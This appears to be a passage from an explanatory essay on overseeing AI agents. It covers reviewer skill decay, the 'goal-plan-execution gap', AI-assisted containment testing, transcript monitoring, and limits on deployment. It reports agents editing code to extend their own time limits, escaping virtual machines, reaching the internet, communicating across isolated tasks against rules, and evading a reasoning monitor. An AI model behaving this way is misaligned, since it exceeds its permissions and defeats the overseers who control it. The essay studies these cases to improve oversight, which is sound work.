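A person can understand an off switch without understanding the model behind it, which is a great advantage when models change quickly. But ten agents that each act every ten seconds would take about 35 actions in those 35 seconds, which begin only after a person or monitor has noticed a problem and given the order. Training without live internet is also easy to understand, but the office assistant couldn't do its job that way. OpenAI also acknowledges that it can't guarantee its boundaries will hold against more capable models.

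### How reliance on agents erodes a reviewer's skill

Reviewers may become less able to oversee agents as the agents become more capable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline. The operator is then least prepared to step in when it matters most.

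If a reviewer checks 20 of the assistant's tasks each working day and one task in 20 contains a serious error, the reviewer can practise on a real error about once a day. If the assistant improves until only one task in 5,000 contains a serious error, that falls to about once a year. The company is much better off overall, but the reviewer is far less likely to recognise an error when one occurs.

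Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is starting to happen with AI agents. They cite studies that link extended use of AI to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and loss of skill, and they worry that beginners may never learn to do the work they are supposed to check. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which overseers become careless and their poor judgements shape later models, since developers commonly train models on human feedback.

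They wrote a position paper, and the evidence on people who oversee agents is still thin. Much of it comes from interviews and developers' own accounts, or from other uses of AI such as essay writing. Anthropic's usage data, which Bengio and colleagues cite, suggests a more mixed picture. Experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often, so some people may be learning which actions to check.

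Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including deliberate pauses in an agent's work, interfaces that help a person catch up with what it has done, rotation between jobs, and regular practice of the underlying skill. A company could also occasionally plant a harmless fake leak in the assistant's log to give the reviewer practice and measure how many leaks they catch.

### The gap between goal, plan and execution

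Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. They also describe a difficulty that remains even if the reviewer stays alert. An agent turns a user's goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and something can go wrong at each step. Their term for the distance between what the user asked for and what the agent does is the "goal-plan-execution gap".

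One example is the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its developers limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

The office assistant could do something similar without leaking anything. If it can't find last quarter's sales figures, it might use an early draft and send a tidy summary to the right colleague. Every action would be within its permissions. A reviewer with a complete map of the action surface would know that the assistant could read the draft, but not that the draft was the wrong file for this job. More capable agents can take on longer tasks, which involve more choices like this.

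Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control and timely intervention. Being able to pause an agent is little use to someone who can't tell when to do it. They did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where staff gave agents ordinary research tasks and examined the results. Some results looked complete, but closer review showed that the agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

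That is useful evidence about what expert reviewers can notice when they have time, though the laboratory was testing agents, not relying on them for daily work. Samir Passi also co-wrote both the paper with Mitchell and the interview study of developers who use coding agents, so these three works are not independent.

### Using AI to explain or test the action surface

One reply to these problems is that more capable AI can also help people understand what an agent can do. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes agents assigned to attack the company's own containment. They found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks OpenAI had meant to isolate. This is some of the best evidence that using AI to test containment can keep working as agents become more capable, because a model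 that is better at finding gaps is also a better tester.

A person still has to decide what the tester should look for and what to conclude if it finds nothing. If an AI model reports a route out, an engineer can check by trying it. If it reports none, Anderson's doubt about hired attackers applies to it too. AI-written proofs could establish whether a route exists when the boundary has a formal specification, but most agents' environments don't have one.

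AI can also review more records than people practically could. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. A person working full time and spending 30 seconds on each flagged transcript would need about 40 years to read them all. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

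An earlier AI search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them only while gathering material for METR, so they did not discover a January incident until August. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the incident the company considers most worrying, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

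Explanations have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the agent's plan, tool calls and results together, but they cite research finding that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. They also warn that as developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. A reviewer who relies on AI help therefore needs to know which records the AI examined and to check a sample of its conclusions against evidence that the agent could not have written.

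### Boundaries that keep their meaning

Another response is to use limits that a person can understand without knowing how capable the agent is. ContractWarden's "deny" setting, for example, means the same thing for a less capable model as for a more capable one. The normative agenda that Baum and colleagues propose lacks this property where it relies on the agent's judgement. The effect of a rule to be discreet with journalists depends on how the model interprets it, and a new model may interpret it differently.

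A clear boundary may still be weak. At OpenAI, the rule "these agents cannot communicate" was clear, but about 1,200 agents broke it. As models improve, the rule can stay the same, but somebody has to keep checking whether the software enforces it and whether the list of protected things is still complete.

The seL4 proofs are the strongest evidence that a boundary can hold however capable the agent is, as long as the proofs' assumptions are true. Evidence about the broader boundaries around agents comes mostly from benchmarks with today's models and from incidents in which a boundary failed.

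### Limits on deployment

A company can also decline to give an agent more power than it can oversee. In Zhu and Cai's version of this, which they call "justified delegation", an organisation should widen what an agent may do only where there is evidence that the organisation can trace the agent's actions, limit its authority, detect failures, recover safely and keep a suitable degree of human control. By this standard, the office assistant wouldn't get a shell until the company could show that it would notice misuse and could repair the damage. Zhu and Cai present this as a guide to judgement, not as a tested rule.

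OpenAI has begun to apply a similar idea to its own research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, links the pace of development to better safeguards. A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

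Whoever decides whether to approve an agent would still have to understand the evidence well enough to refuse, including what the tests covered and what the agent could access that they did not cover. Anthropic's testing before release did not show misalignment as severe as that seen in its incidents, so a decision based on such tests could have approved the models involved.

OpenAI discovered its long-running model's behaviour while few people were using the model, and it could pause their access, which is some evidence that limited deployment works. Its later pauses show that a large developer can stop, at least for a few days and after something has gone wrong. It is less clear whether companies would hold back a profitable agent because they didn't understand it well enough.

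A milder limit is to slow agents down. Ten assistants that each acted once every five minutes would take 960 actions in a working day, as many as one reviewer could check. Most companies would not want this delay for every action, but they might accept it for actions that nobody can undo.
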